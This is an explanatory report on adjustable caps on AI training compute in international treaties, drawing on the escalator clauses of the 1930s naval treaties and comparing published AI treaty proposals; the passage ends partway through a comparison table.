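# Adjustable AI caps: treaty limits that change under agreed rules

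## What an adjustable cap is and why a fixed one loses its meaning

An adjustable cap is a limit in a treaty that can rise or fall under rules the parties agreed in advance, without a new treaty. In AI policy, the limit usually applies to training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. The naval treaties of the 1930s used the same device, with clauses that loosened limits on warships if certain events occurred. As of December 2026, no treaty capping AI training compute is in force, so anyone drafting one has to rely on proposals, compute thresholds in domestic law, treaties on other subjects and theory, none of which is a record of how a compute cap has worked in practice.

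### Compute, caps and thresholds

A model's training compute is the total number of small arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP, used to train it. Chip makers quote a similar-looking figure, FLOP per second, which measures speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10^25 is ten times that. By the article's figures, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

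Regulators care about what a model can do, but they have practical reasons to count FLOP. Models trained with more compute generally perform better. A developer can estimate the FLOP count before training starts, an inspector can check it afterwards, and only a few companies can pay for the largest runs. Still, FLOP only roughly indicate capability. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply, but in later versions accuracy jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and not from the models. Either way, nobody can tell from a treaty's FLOP limit which abilities a model just below it will have.

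There is also no agreed way to count training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long phase in which a model learns from a huge and varied body of data. The European Union's AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The choice matters because work after pre-training can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and in some cases more than a twentyfold one, at a small fraction of the cost. A treaty that sets a limit in FLOP without specifying which compute counts therefore leaves much of the limit undefined.

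A compute cap is the most training compute that a developer may legally use for one AI model. A reporting threshold is an amount of compute above which training remains legal but duties such as notice or monitoring apply. People often confuse the two, partly because both are given as a number of FLOP. The best-known figures in law so far, 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in an American executive order that President Trump has since revoked, are reporting thresholds. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* favours using thresholds this way, as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. It also describes proposals for a second, higher threshold that would act as a cap. Nobody could develop or deploy a model above it, with narrow exceptions, for instance for a multinational safety consortium or for a model with strong evidence of safety. A treaty could include both a reporting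 threshold and a cap.

A fixed reporting threshold and a fixed cap become outdated in different ways. As budgets grow, more models cross the reporting threshold, which adds to the regulator's workload. Only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time the article appeared. Meanwhile, other models become capable enough to worry about without ever reaching the threshold. A cap that everyone obeys has only this second problem, because no models exceed it.

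### The arithmetic of a fixed cap

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. It improves when better training methods, model designs or use of data reduce the FLOP needed for the same result.

Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, and that a treaty fixes a cap at 10^24 FLOP. A model that would need 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP on the day the treaty starts is 27 times over the limit. A developer can match it with 9 × 10^24 FLOP after one year, 3 × 10^24 after two, and 10^24 after three, which is legal. Nobody has cheated and the cap has not changed, but it now allows a model with capabilities it was written to rule out by a wide margin.

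A cap of 10^24 FLOP is about one twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could train a model as capable as GPT-4 under that cap after a little less than three years.

Threefold is an illustrative round number. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that the gain is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the gain over three years is four doublings, a factor of 16, so developers could do within the cap what took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. Other estimates vary more widely than these two figures, but any steady gain weakens a fixed cap, and the rate only affects how soon.

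Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a base year. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a fixed cap *C* permits effective compute of *C* × *g*^*t* after *t* years. To hold effective compute steady, the cap has to fall to *C* / *g*^*t*. If *g* is three, a cap of 10^24 would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years.

A fixed cap still slows progress a good deal. Between 2010 and May 2024, with no cap anywhere, the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year. With efficiency also improving threefold a year, effective compute grows twelve- to fifteenfold a year. For a developer already at the limit, a fixed cap stops the growth in compute but not the gains in efficiency. This slowdown may be enough if the parties only want time, but not if they want to prevent a certain class of model from existing.

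The calculation also assumes that efficiency improves at the same pace under a cap as without one, which nobody has been able to observe. Progress might slow, since researchers could no longer test ideas in very large runs. It might equally speed up, because better algorithms would be one of the few legal ways to build a better model. Developers could also use more compute when the model is running, letting it work longer on each answer. A cap on training compute does not count this, so models could still improve even if the cap were perfectly corrected for algorithmic efficiency.

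The first prominent call for a ceiling that falls as training algorithms become more efficient dates from March 2023. It came in a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. An open letter had just asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which Yudkowsky thought was far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and a falling ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, with no exception for governments or militaries. He didn't say where the ceiling should start or how fast it should fall, and a treaty drafter would need to know both.

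### Three ways to move the number

Parties to a treaty might change a cap because compute requirements have fallen, because another state has broken the limit or never accepted it, or because people have learned how to make larger models safe. Each reason calls for its own kind of rule, but every rule has a trigger variable, the measured quantity or event that causes the cap to change.

An **escalator clause** lets a party exceed the limit, or raises the limit, when a named event occurs, typically an act by another state. For example, if a state outside the treaty trains a model above the cap, every party may train up to the same size after giving notice.

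An **indexed cap** follows a formula tied to a measured quantity, such as algorithmic efficiency. For example, each January the treaty's secretariat might divide the cap by the previous year's efficiency gain.

**Conditional loosening** means raising the cap once inspectors or another agreed body have verified evidence of safety. For example, a treaty could let the parties' council double the cap after inspectors confirm that the developers' safeguards held in every test at the current limit.

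With an index, the parties negotiate the formula in advance and have little left to decide later, provided they trust the measurement. An escalator clause takes effect only when somebody acts, so applying it depends on establishing that the act really happened. Conditional loosening requires the most judgement, since evidence of safety does not come as a single number. A treaty could contain all three rules, and they could conflict. For example, a rival's training run might entitle every party to go well above the cap in the same year that the index lowers it by two thirds. If the treaty does not specify which rule prevails, the parties would have to settle that question at the worst time, when the rules are already in conflict.

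An adjustable cap differs from ordinary renegotiation because the parties consent once, when they accept the rule, and later changes bind them without another ratification. In an ordinary renegotiation, all the parties must agree on a new number, sign an amendment and ratify it, and the old number stands until they finish. A fixed compute cap grows weaker every year, so a party that wants a looser limit can get one by stalling.

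Conditional loosening comes closest to renegotiation, because somebody still has to decide whether to loosen the cap. It differs in that the treaty sets in advance who decides, on what evidence, and by what majority. A clause that commits the parties only to "review" the cap every two years sets none of these, so it just schedules a renegotiation.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

Governments are still far from bargaining over such clauses. The closest thing to a demand for them from inside the industry is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement from July 2026. More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed it, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Fortune). They wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to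 pace AI progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they want to be able to pause later, with a third party's support, rather than pause now. An adjustable compute cap would fit the statement's general wording, but so would many other schemes.

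A cap would mean little without the United States and China. At a summit in Washington in September, their presidents agreed to a regular dialogue about AI and a channel through which each government could alert the other to AI incidents. The two governments described the outcome in similar terms, except that the White House says "super intelligence" where Beijing says AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel was not yet operating in mid-November. The US broadcaster VOA (2026), relaying Reuters, reported that the two sides still communicated largely through direct contact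 between senior officials.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a new position for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

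Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA noted that neither government put this into a written statement after the talks. Even if both governments honor it, the agreement covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit AI training.

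American policy is hostile to international controls on AI. After the summit, VOA quoted Trump as declaring that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Washington does restrict compute, but one-sidedly. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. At home, Washington relies on a voluntary accord with the large AI companies. On 3 December, officials and companies set dates for carrying it out, including the end of December for hiring outside auditors and the end of January 2027 for minimum internal controls, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of the listed milestones limits how much compute a company may use.

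Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times before Shenzhen, thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and nothing the two governments have announced since gives much reason to disagree. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in October that the incident channel would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then a threshold, agreed by the two governments, at which one must notify the other. That threshold would be a modest trigger variable, so the channel may still be worth watching for anyone drafting a cap.

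## How the naval escalator clauses of the 1930s worked

The naval treaties of the 1930s are unusually well documented. Their texts survive, along with many of the telegrams in which diplomats argued over when a limit could change, so historians can follow how the escalator clauses were used almost week by week. The treaties are only an analogy for a compute cap, because warships take years to build and are harder to hide than a training run, although Japan hid the true size of the two largest battleships ever built.

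The first naval limitation treaty, signed in Washington in 1922, capped the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, but not the number of their smaller ships. A treaty signed in London in April 1930 added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and contained the provision that newspapers came to call the escalator clause. A second London treaty, signed in March 1936, had several such clauses. The treaties measured fleets in tons of displacement, roughly the weight of a ship ready for sea but without its fuel.

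### Article 21 of the 1930 treaty

All five governments signed the 1930 treaty, but only three of them, the United States, Britain (with its dominions) and Japan, accepted Part III, which set quotas for the smaller ships. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, a transcript on a naval history website, gives these quotas in tons of completed ships:

| Category | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
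|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The parties had to dispose of any excess gradually and meet these figures on 31 December 1936, the day the treaty expired. Article 17 let them move tonnage between destroyers and the lighter cruisers, up to a tenth of the receiving category's quota.

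A party could use Article 21, the escalator clause, if new construction by a power outside Part III "materially affected" the requirements of its national security. Each party judged this for itself, because the clause says "in the opinion of that Party". The treaty named no tribunal and set no standard of evidence or minimum amount of foreign building.

The party then had to notify the other two, specifying how much it would add, in which categories, and why. It didn't have to wait or get their consent. As soon as it gave notice, each of the others could make a proportionate increase in the same categories without having to show that it was threatened itself. The governments also had to consult promptly through diplomatic channels, but nothing in the article allowed the consultation to stop an increase.

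This clause was very loose, because it had no ceiling and the only check on its use was the other parties' right to match any increase. A party that added ships under it gained on the outsider that had alarmed it, but not on the other two parties, because they could add ships too. No party could invoke the clause because another party was building within its own quota.

The treaty divided cruisers into heavy and light by the size of their guns. It also left unclear whether another party's increase in light cruisers would entitle the United States to build heavy ones. American officials disagreed about this in 1930 and never settled the question.

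### Why Britain wanted the clause

France and Italy had accepted the treaty's rules on battleships and a limit on the size of a submarine, but not the quotas for cruisers, destroyers and submarines in Part III. A later agreement was to settle when and on what terms Part III would bind them. Britain had therefore fixed its numbers relative to the United States and Japan only, while the two navies nearest to its home waters and its Mediterranean route could build as many of these ships as they liked. If they expanded, Britain would have had to accept the new balance or break the treaty, unless it had an escape clause. Neither the United States nor Japan was as exposed to French and Italian building.

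The count of outsiders' warships depended partly on how the ships were classified. In May 1936 Winston Churchill, then a backbencher, asked the prime minister whether an earlier statement about using the escalator clause for cruisers still held. According to Hansard (1936), the official record of the British Parliament, he was told that the statement had concerned ships the French classed as "destroyer leaders". That had been the general term for them until about 18 months earlier, but a British government publication now listed them as cruisers. This change of label gave France more cruisers on paper and Britain a better argument for building its own, though the ships were the same. A compute treaty would face the same problem if its trigger were an outsider's "training run above the cap" and the parties counted fine-tuning or synthetic data differently.

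### The failed attempt to agree on an exception

Britain decided early to keep more destroyers than its quota allowed. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, Davis (1936) reported on 3 February 1936 that the head of the Royal Navy had just told an American admiral in London about Britain's plans. Britain would scrap its surplus cruisers to meet the treaty total of 339,000 tons, but it intended to invoke the escalator clause to keep 40,000 tons of "over-age" destroyers in addition to the 150,000 tons of modern ones it wanted. "Over-age" ships were past the age at which the treaty allowed a navy to replace them, which was 12 years for the older destroyers.

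In May, the British first tried to get the same result by agreement. According to Hansard, the Admiralty's spokesman told Parliament on 21 May that negotiations were under way. He expected Britain to have 117 completed destroyers within the quota at the end of the year, 43 of them already more than 12 years old. The extra tonnage would let Britain keep 37 more, all past that age, which it would otherwise have to scrap, so the proposal would not have added any newly built ships.

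The British approach still failed. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, summarised his government's reply in a telegram of 4 June, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*. Washington appreciated the spirit in which Britain wished to settle the matter by friendly negotiation, but preferred that Britain invoke Article 21. If Britain did so, the United States reserved the right to keep a proportionate excess of its own.

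Hull gave no reason in the telegram, but two are easy to see. First, the Senate had approved the 1930 treaty on the express understanding that no secret letters or agreements modified the text, so a private exception would have been awkward to defend at home. Second, Article 21 already set out what the other parties would get in return, and a negotiated exception would have reopened that question. Press reports from Tokyo in May suggested that Japan might ask to keep part of its surplus submarines as compensation (*Japanese Cautious*, in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers). Japan had about 74,000 tons of submarines and was due to reduce that to about 52,000.

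On 24 June a member of Parliament asked whether the government would invoke the clause at once, since the Americans and Japanese were reluctant to discuss the proposal. The First Lord of the Admiralty replied only that the question was still under consideration, according to Hansard. The American position was public by then, at least in outline. Evening Star's *Naval Strength* (1936) described an unpublished communication in which Washington treated the escalator clause as the only way to increase naval strength under the treaty. It also reported that the State Department was not expected to object if Britain used the clause.

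Papers Past's *Naval Strength* reported that Britain gave way on 15 July and handed formal notes to the American and Japanese ambassadors in London. The talks broke down because one party insisted on using an existing procedure, not because of the destroyers, which the Americans were quite willing to let Britain keep.

### Destroyers, then submarines, then cruisers

Under the matching right, if one party with quota *Q* added *q* tons, another party with quota *R* could add *R* × *q* / *Q* tons. Britain was adding 40,000 tons to a destroyer quota of 150,000. The United States had the same quota and could add the same amount, and Japan, with a quota of 105,500, could add about 28,000.

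The United States announced in August that it would follow "very reluctantly", as quoted in the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936). Japan didn't have 28,000 tons of old destroyers to keep, so it proposed to keep the 11,059 tons it did have and make up the rest with 15,598 tons of submarines, according to a report in Papers Past. The total was 26,657 tons, slightly less than Japan's entitlement. Japan gave no legal argument in its note for swapping one type of ship for another.

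The British government took this calmly at first. In a telegram of 7 September, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*, the American ambassador reported what Robert Craigie of the Foreign Office had told him: the British were not inclined to find the practical consequences "very alarming", though they wanted to know how Japan had reached its figures. The U.S. State Department's *List of Papers*, a guide to the published correspondence of 1936, refers to "British alarm" in its summary of the telegram, which is nearly the opposite of what Craigie said.

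Washington was stricter. On 10 September it said that Japan had no legal right to keep submarines in place of destroyers unless it invoked Article 21 itself. Under the article, a party responding to another's invocation had to stay in the category the first party had named. Letting Japan answer destroyers with submarines would have left the separate quotas with little meaning. If Japan instead invoked the clause itself for submarines, the other parties would at least gain a right to add submarines too.

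The right to a proportionate increase was worth more to some parties than to others. According to a London report in Papers Past's *Japanese Navy*, the British Empire had 36 submarines within the age limit, totalling 44,769 tons, and 13 worn-out ones. It had no surplus over its quota of 52,700 tons to match Japan's. A party could benefit from the right only as far as it could produce ships in time, and by this late date that meant keeping old ships that were due to be scrapped.

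Japan accepted the American procedure in December. A Japanese diplomat told the State Department that his government still held its earlier view about the submarines, but would invoke Article 21 because the Americans had suggested it and because national defence required it "in the present international situation". *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records the conversation and the American answer. The United States didn't question Japan's right to be "the sole judge" of whether its security made the submarines necessary, provided that it used Article 21, "the only method provided by the Treaty for raising the tonnage limits".

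Article 21 required new construction by an outside power, but Japan named none in this conversation and the Americans did not ask about it. By the end of the year, this condition had become a formality, while the requirement to give formal notice had become stricter. The United States also held Britain to the notice requirement when Britain wanted to keep five old light cruisers above its quota, and Britain invoked the clause a second time on Christmas Eve.

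The State Department's list and the notes themselves give this sequence for 1936:

| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Britain | Invokes Article 21 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers |
| 14 August | United States | Announces that it will use its matching right |
| 31 August | Japan | Claims 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines in reply |
| 5 November | United States | Decides to keep 19,000 tons of destroyers by transfer under Article 17 |
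| 24 December | Britain | Invokes Article 21 to keep five light cruisers |
| 28 December | Japan | Invokes Article 21 to keep the 15,598 tons of submarines |
| 29 December | United States, Japan | Answer the British step with cruiser increases of their own |
| 30 December | United States | Announces a matching increase in submarines |

Britain invoked the clause twice and Japan once, and the other parties claimed their matching rights each time Britain did. Evening Post's *Escalator Clause* (1936), a two-sentence newspaper item, reported Japan's formal notice. Some histories of the period wrongly say that no party ever invoked the clause.

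The amounts varied. Japan answered Britain's five cruisers by keeping just one, the *Tsushima*, of 3,120 tons, Saito informed Washington in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. The United States claimed a proportionate increase in cruisers but, according to Evening Star's *British Naval Strength* (1936), had no over-age cruisers to keep. The same newspaper reported that transferring 19,000 tons from the cruiser quota would bring the American destroyer total to 209,000 tons, against Britain's 190,000. A tenth of the original 150,000-ton destroyer quota would have been only 15,000 tons, so the Americans seem to have calculated the transfer as a tenth of the quota as already raised to 190,000. If so, two modest allowances had compounded, and the United States, which had escalated "very reluctantly", was entitled to more destroyers than Britain, which had escalated first.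 A compute treaty with both an escalator and a transfer rule would need to specify whether the transfer percentage applies to the original cap or the raised one.

### What the 1936 treaty changed

The second London treaty was narrower than the first. Japan wanted a common upper limit that would allow it the same total tonnage as Britain and the United States. The others refused, and Japan left the conference in January 1936. Italy stayed but would not sign, for political reasons that its delegates said they would present as technical ones. Without Japan, the remaining three countries, the United States, Britain and France, no longer tried to limit the total size of a fleet. Instead, they limited the size and armament of each ship and promised to give one another details of every major vessel at least four months before starting to build it. Norman Davis, the chief American negotiator, told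 the senators who had to ratify the treaty that the lack of limits on total fleet size was regrettable but unavoidable (Davis (1936), *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*).

A limit on each ship is closer to a compute cap than a fleet quota is, since a compute cap also restricts the single model and not the number of models. The negotiators knew that Japan might exceed it. Five days after Japan left, President Roosevelt was already asking for an escape clause to cover the case. The result, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, was a set of separate clauses in place of the one loose clause of 1930:

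| Clause | Trigger | Waiting period | Extent of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930, Article 21 | New construction by a power outside Part III | None | No ceiling; others match in proportion |
| 1936, Article 4(2) | A Washington treaty power has not accepted 14-inch guns by a set date | None | Battleship guns go from 14 to 16 inches |
| 1936, Article 6(2) | Cruiser building by any power | None beyond the ordinary advance notice | Cruisers of up to 10,000 tons |
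| 1936, Article 25 | A non-party authorises, builds or acquires an oversize ship | Three months | As far as the party's security requires |
| 1936, Article 26 | Any other change of circumstances | Three months | The current year's building programme only |

Article 25 was the main successor to Article 21, and it was tighter in two ways. First, its trigger was a specific event, a non-party's ship that broke the limits, whereas Article 21 required only foreign building that a party found worrying. Second, a party that wanted to depart from the limits had to notify the others, state exactly how far it would depart, and consult them for three months to try to keep the departure as small as possible. If they reached no agreement, each could still depart from the limits. The drafters defined a month as thirty days to prevent disputes about when the period ended.

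Article 26 covered everything else that might alarm a government. A party could invoke it without pointing to an oversize ship, but could then only change its building programme for the current year. On a plain reading, it could not build ships larger than the treaty allowed. A third provision, Article 24, let a party at war suspend any or all of its obligations.

### The switch from 14-inch to 16-inch guns

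The automatic clause grew out of a disagreement between Britain and the United States. Britain wanted to limit battleship guns to 14 inches, but the Americans would accept this only if Japan did too. The parties therefore set the limit at 14 inches, but agreed that it would rise to 16 if any power that had signed the Washington treaty failed to accept the lower limit before the new treaty came into force, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest.

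The trigger required no judgment, which made it about as clear-cut as a trigger can be. But the parties did not know which limit would apply until the deadline. In July 1936 Japan told Britain that it had no intention of joining the treaty under present conditions. The United States asked whether that settled the matter, and Britain answered that no one could presume Japan had refused the gun limit unless it declared a refusal before April 1937. For the next nine months the legal limit remained 14 inches, though it would probably rise to 16.

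Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, had little doubt that Japan would reject the 14-inch limit on battleship guns. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (Grew, 1936), he reported on 18 December that naval attachés there expected Japan to reject the limit and thought it might build battleships of up to 50,000 tons. The British ambassador had told him in confidence that the Japanese were testing 16-inch and even 18-inch guns. Grew added that if Japan meant to keep to 14 inches, it had every interest in saying so promptly.

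Early in 1937 the British made a last attempt to get Japan to accept the 14-inch limit. According to a U.S. State Department telegram, they planned to tell Tokyo that the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Germany, the Soviet Union and several smaller naval powers had all agreed to it, with an exception for two Soviet ships, and to ask whether Japan wished to be the only one opposed. Japan declined to commit to 14 inches, and the limit went up.

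The default was the looser limit, so one government outside the treaty could raise the cap for everyone by doing nothing. The proviso gave Japan no incentive to join, since Japan was planning guns far larger than either limit allowed. It may still have been the right bargain, because without it the Americans might not have accepted a 14-inch limit at all. A compute treaty would have the same weakness if its cap doubled unless every major AI power had signed by a certain date, because the state most eager to train large models could get a higher cap by staying out.

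### Battleships nobody could prove

Japan laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937 and a second ship of the same class in March 1938. *Yamato* displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the treaty limit of 35,000, and carried 18.1-inch guns. Japan was no longer bound by any treaty, but building ships over the limit was the event that Article 25 described.

The other powers strongly suspected that Japan was building ships beyond the limits, but they could not point to a specific ship as proof. The Japanese navy minister had said openly in December 1936 that the navy intended to keep its construction secret. In February 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked Japan for an assurance that it was not exceeding the limits, and Japan refused to give one.

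In a telegram of 8 March, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Hull (1938) wrote that using Article 25 was "open to serious objection" because there was no completely convincing evidence that a non-party had authorised, built or acquired an oversize ship. He said that Japan's refusal to give information, however, did affect American security. He wanted escalation to give complete freedom over the size of battleships and their guns, with no new upper limit.

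In 1936, a government acting under Article 21 had only to state its opinion, and nobody asked for proof. Article 25 made the right to exceed the limits depend on a fact, which in this case was hidden inside a Japanese naval dockyard. Defining the trigger more precisely made it easier for a country outside the treaty to obstruct it through secrecy. Article 26 covered changes of circumstances, which surely include a refusal to disclose, but it released a party only from its annual programme.

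The parties got round this by agreeing to treat the suspicion as enough. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol signed June 30, 1938* contains correspondence from February to the end of June, including messages from the British and French foreign ministers. At the end of March the governments gave notice that they would depart from the limits, and they then consulted for three months. On 30 June they signed a protocol that raised the maximum battleship size from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches.

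The consultation seems to deserve credit for the ceiling. Hull had asked for none in March, and if the talks had failed, each party could have built ships of any size. But the new limit had no real connection to the ships that had prompted it. The *Yamato* was about 19,000 tons over the raised limit, and the parties could not have deliberately matched her because they didn't know how large she was. An AI treaty with a similar clause would probably meet this problem sooner, since a training run in a foreign data centre is harder to observe than a battleship on a slipway. One remedy would be for a refusal to answer a formal request to trigger a fixed, limited increase by itself. The drafters of 1936 either hadn't thought of this or hadn't managed to agree on it.

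### Who could use a higher limit

A higher limit helps only parties that can build up to it. All three parties gained the legal right to 16-inch guns in April 1937, but by then Britain had already committed to 14-inch guns for its new battleships.

The treaties had barred the main powers from starting replacement battleships until the end of 1936, and Britain wanted new ones as soon as possible. A battleship's guns and turrets took longer to make than almost anything else on board, so the Admiralty had to choose them well before it laid a keel. It chose 14-inch guns, the size it was urging everyone else to adopt, and laid down the first two ships of the *King George V* class on 1 January 1937, the first day the treaties allowed. Japan still had three months to give its answer. Changing the guns afterwards would have required new turrets and a new design, causing a long delay while Germany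 was rearming.

The American *North Carolina* class was a few months behind, which left time to switch to larger guns. Its designers had planned 14-inch turrets but allowed for 16-inch ones instead. The navy made the change in the summer of 1937 and laid down the first ship in October. But the armour had been designed to resist 14-inch shells, and it was too late to redesign the ship around thicker plate. Navy General Board, a site for naval enthusiasts, attributes the different outcomes to politics, budget calendars, industrial capacity and the need to keep contractors in continuous work, as well as to the treaty date.

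The rise to 45,000 tons took even longer to have any effect. The American navy used it for the *Iowa* class. It laid down the first ship in June 1940, two years after the protocol, and commissioned it in February 1943. The treaty was due to expire on 31 December 1942, so the first ship to use the 1938 adjustment entered service after the limit would have lapsed anyway. Britain, which had said it would stop at 40,000 tons for the time being, began two larger battleships in 1939 and finished neither.

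The closest equivalent of a shipyard for compute is a data centre. If a cap doubles overnight, a developer with idle chips can use the new limit within weeks, while one that built only enough for the old cap may have to wait for power, buildings and hardware. An escalator clause that gave every party equal rights would then favour whichever had the most spare capacity, so the parties would have a reason to build more capacity than the cap let them use, in case it rose. Advance notice reduces this advantage only if it gives the slower party time to catch up, and three months was far too short for battleships.

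In 1936, Britain could raise its destroyer numbers at once because it only had to stop scrapping ships that were already afloat. The practical value of the escalator clause therefore depended on the treaty's rules for disposing of old ships.

### The Anglo-German agreement of 1935

Britain also tried a different kind of adjustable limit with Germany, which was outside the naval treaties. The Treaty of Versailles had restricted Germany to a small fleet and banned it from having submarines. In June 1935 Britain agreed to let Germany exceed these limits and have a fleet of up to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's total naval tonnage.

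In the terms used for compute, this was an indexed cap, tied to the size of the British fleet. For every 100 tons that Britain added, Germany could add 35. During the talks, the Germans had offered to treat the ratio as permanent and keep to it "in all circumstances", according to a British memorandum that Bingham forwarded to Washington in 1935. The agreement therefore provided that building by other countries would not change the ratio, though Germany could ask Britain to review the situation if another country's exceptional construction upset the general balance.

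A separate escalator clause covered submarines. Germany could build up to 45 per cent of British submarine tonnage, or up to 100 per cent if it decided that the situation made this necessary. It first had to give Britain notice and hold a "friendly discussion". As with Article 21, the party that wanted more was the sole judge of whether it was needed, but unlike Article 21, this clause set a ceiling. Germany used the clause in December 1938, when it gave notice that it would build up to parity. The required discussion took place in Berlin and did not change the decision.

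On 28 April 1939 Hitler denounced the whole agreement. He complained that Britain, which had promised to defend Poland, was trying to encircle Germany. This complaint was unrelated to the agreement's numerical limits. The submarine clause already allowed him all the submarines he needed, and the German surface fleet was still well below its 35 per cent limit, so a more generous formula would probably not have kept him in the agreement.

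### What the clauses caused and what they did not

The order of events mostly suggests that the escalator clauses did not cause the collapse of naval limitation, although the limits rose before they disappeared. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, eighteen months before anyone invoked Article 21. When ministers presented the 1936 treaty to the Commons, they traced its origin to the expiry of the earlier treaty and the Japanese demand for equal total tonnage (Hansard, 1937). The fleet quotas ended because Japan would no longer accept a lower ratio and the other parties would not offer a higher one, a dispute that no clause about third parties could have resolved.

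Japan planned the *Yamato* while the 35,000-ton limit was in force for everyone else, and laid her down more than seven months before the others raised it, so she was not a response to escalation either. If anything, she shows that an escalator clause can release the parties that remain in a treaty but can't restrain a rival that has left.

The clauses' actual effects were more modest. Article 21 kept tens of thousands of tons of old ships from being scrapped, and it spread the increase from one category to three. Within six months, Britain's increase in destroyers led Japan to increase its submarines, which in turn led the United States to claim more submarines. The New Zealand Herald's editorial was right that none of this broke the treaty and that all of it came from the clause. The 1937 switch put 16-inch guns on the *North Carolina* class. The 1938 protocol allowed the *Iowa* class,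 although the United States would surely have built ships of that size once it was at war, even without the protocol.

The clauses also had some merit. The United States, Britain and France changed their limits twice after Japan had left, in 1937 and 1938, and none of them left the treaty or openly ignored it either time. They kept exchanging information about their ships until the war. When war came, Article 24 allowed Britain and France to suspend their obligations, and the limits soon ceased to have any practical effect.

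Article 21 is a doubtful precedent. Nobody used it for six years, and all three invocations came in the treaty's last six months, the last two within eight days of its expiry. By then the parties had little future cooperation to lose by escalating and little time to benefit from it. A government that invoked a similar clause in the third year of a twenty-year compute treaty would have far more at stake, and so would the governments deciding whether to match it.

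## What AI treaty drafts say about moving the cap

The published proposals for an AI treaty all let the limits change, but most leave the size of the change to be decided later. Researchers wrote the proposals, and no government has negotiated over any of them, so they are good evidence of what drafters have considered but not of what states would accept.

Four proposals give enough detail to compare. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty that would ban training above a set amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a stricter ban and was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation. *AI 2040*, published by the nonprofit AI Futures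 Project in July 2026, is a scenario built around a recommended deal called Plan A. The same group published *How to pace the US frontier* in August. It covers only the United States, though the group thinks most of it would also suit an international deal.

| Proposal | Starting limit | What moves it | Direction | How precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP per model | Yearly review | Down | No formula |
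| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP per model | A decision under the agreement | Either | No formula |
| Plan A | Fourfold yearly growth in chip production | The calendar, then AI ability | Up, then a pause | A growth rate, then judgement |
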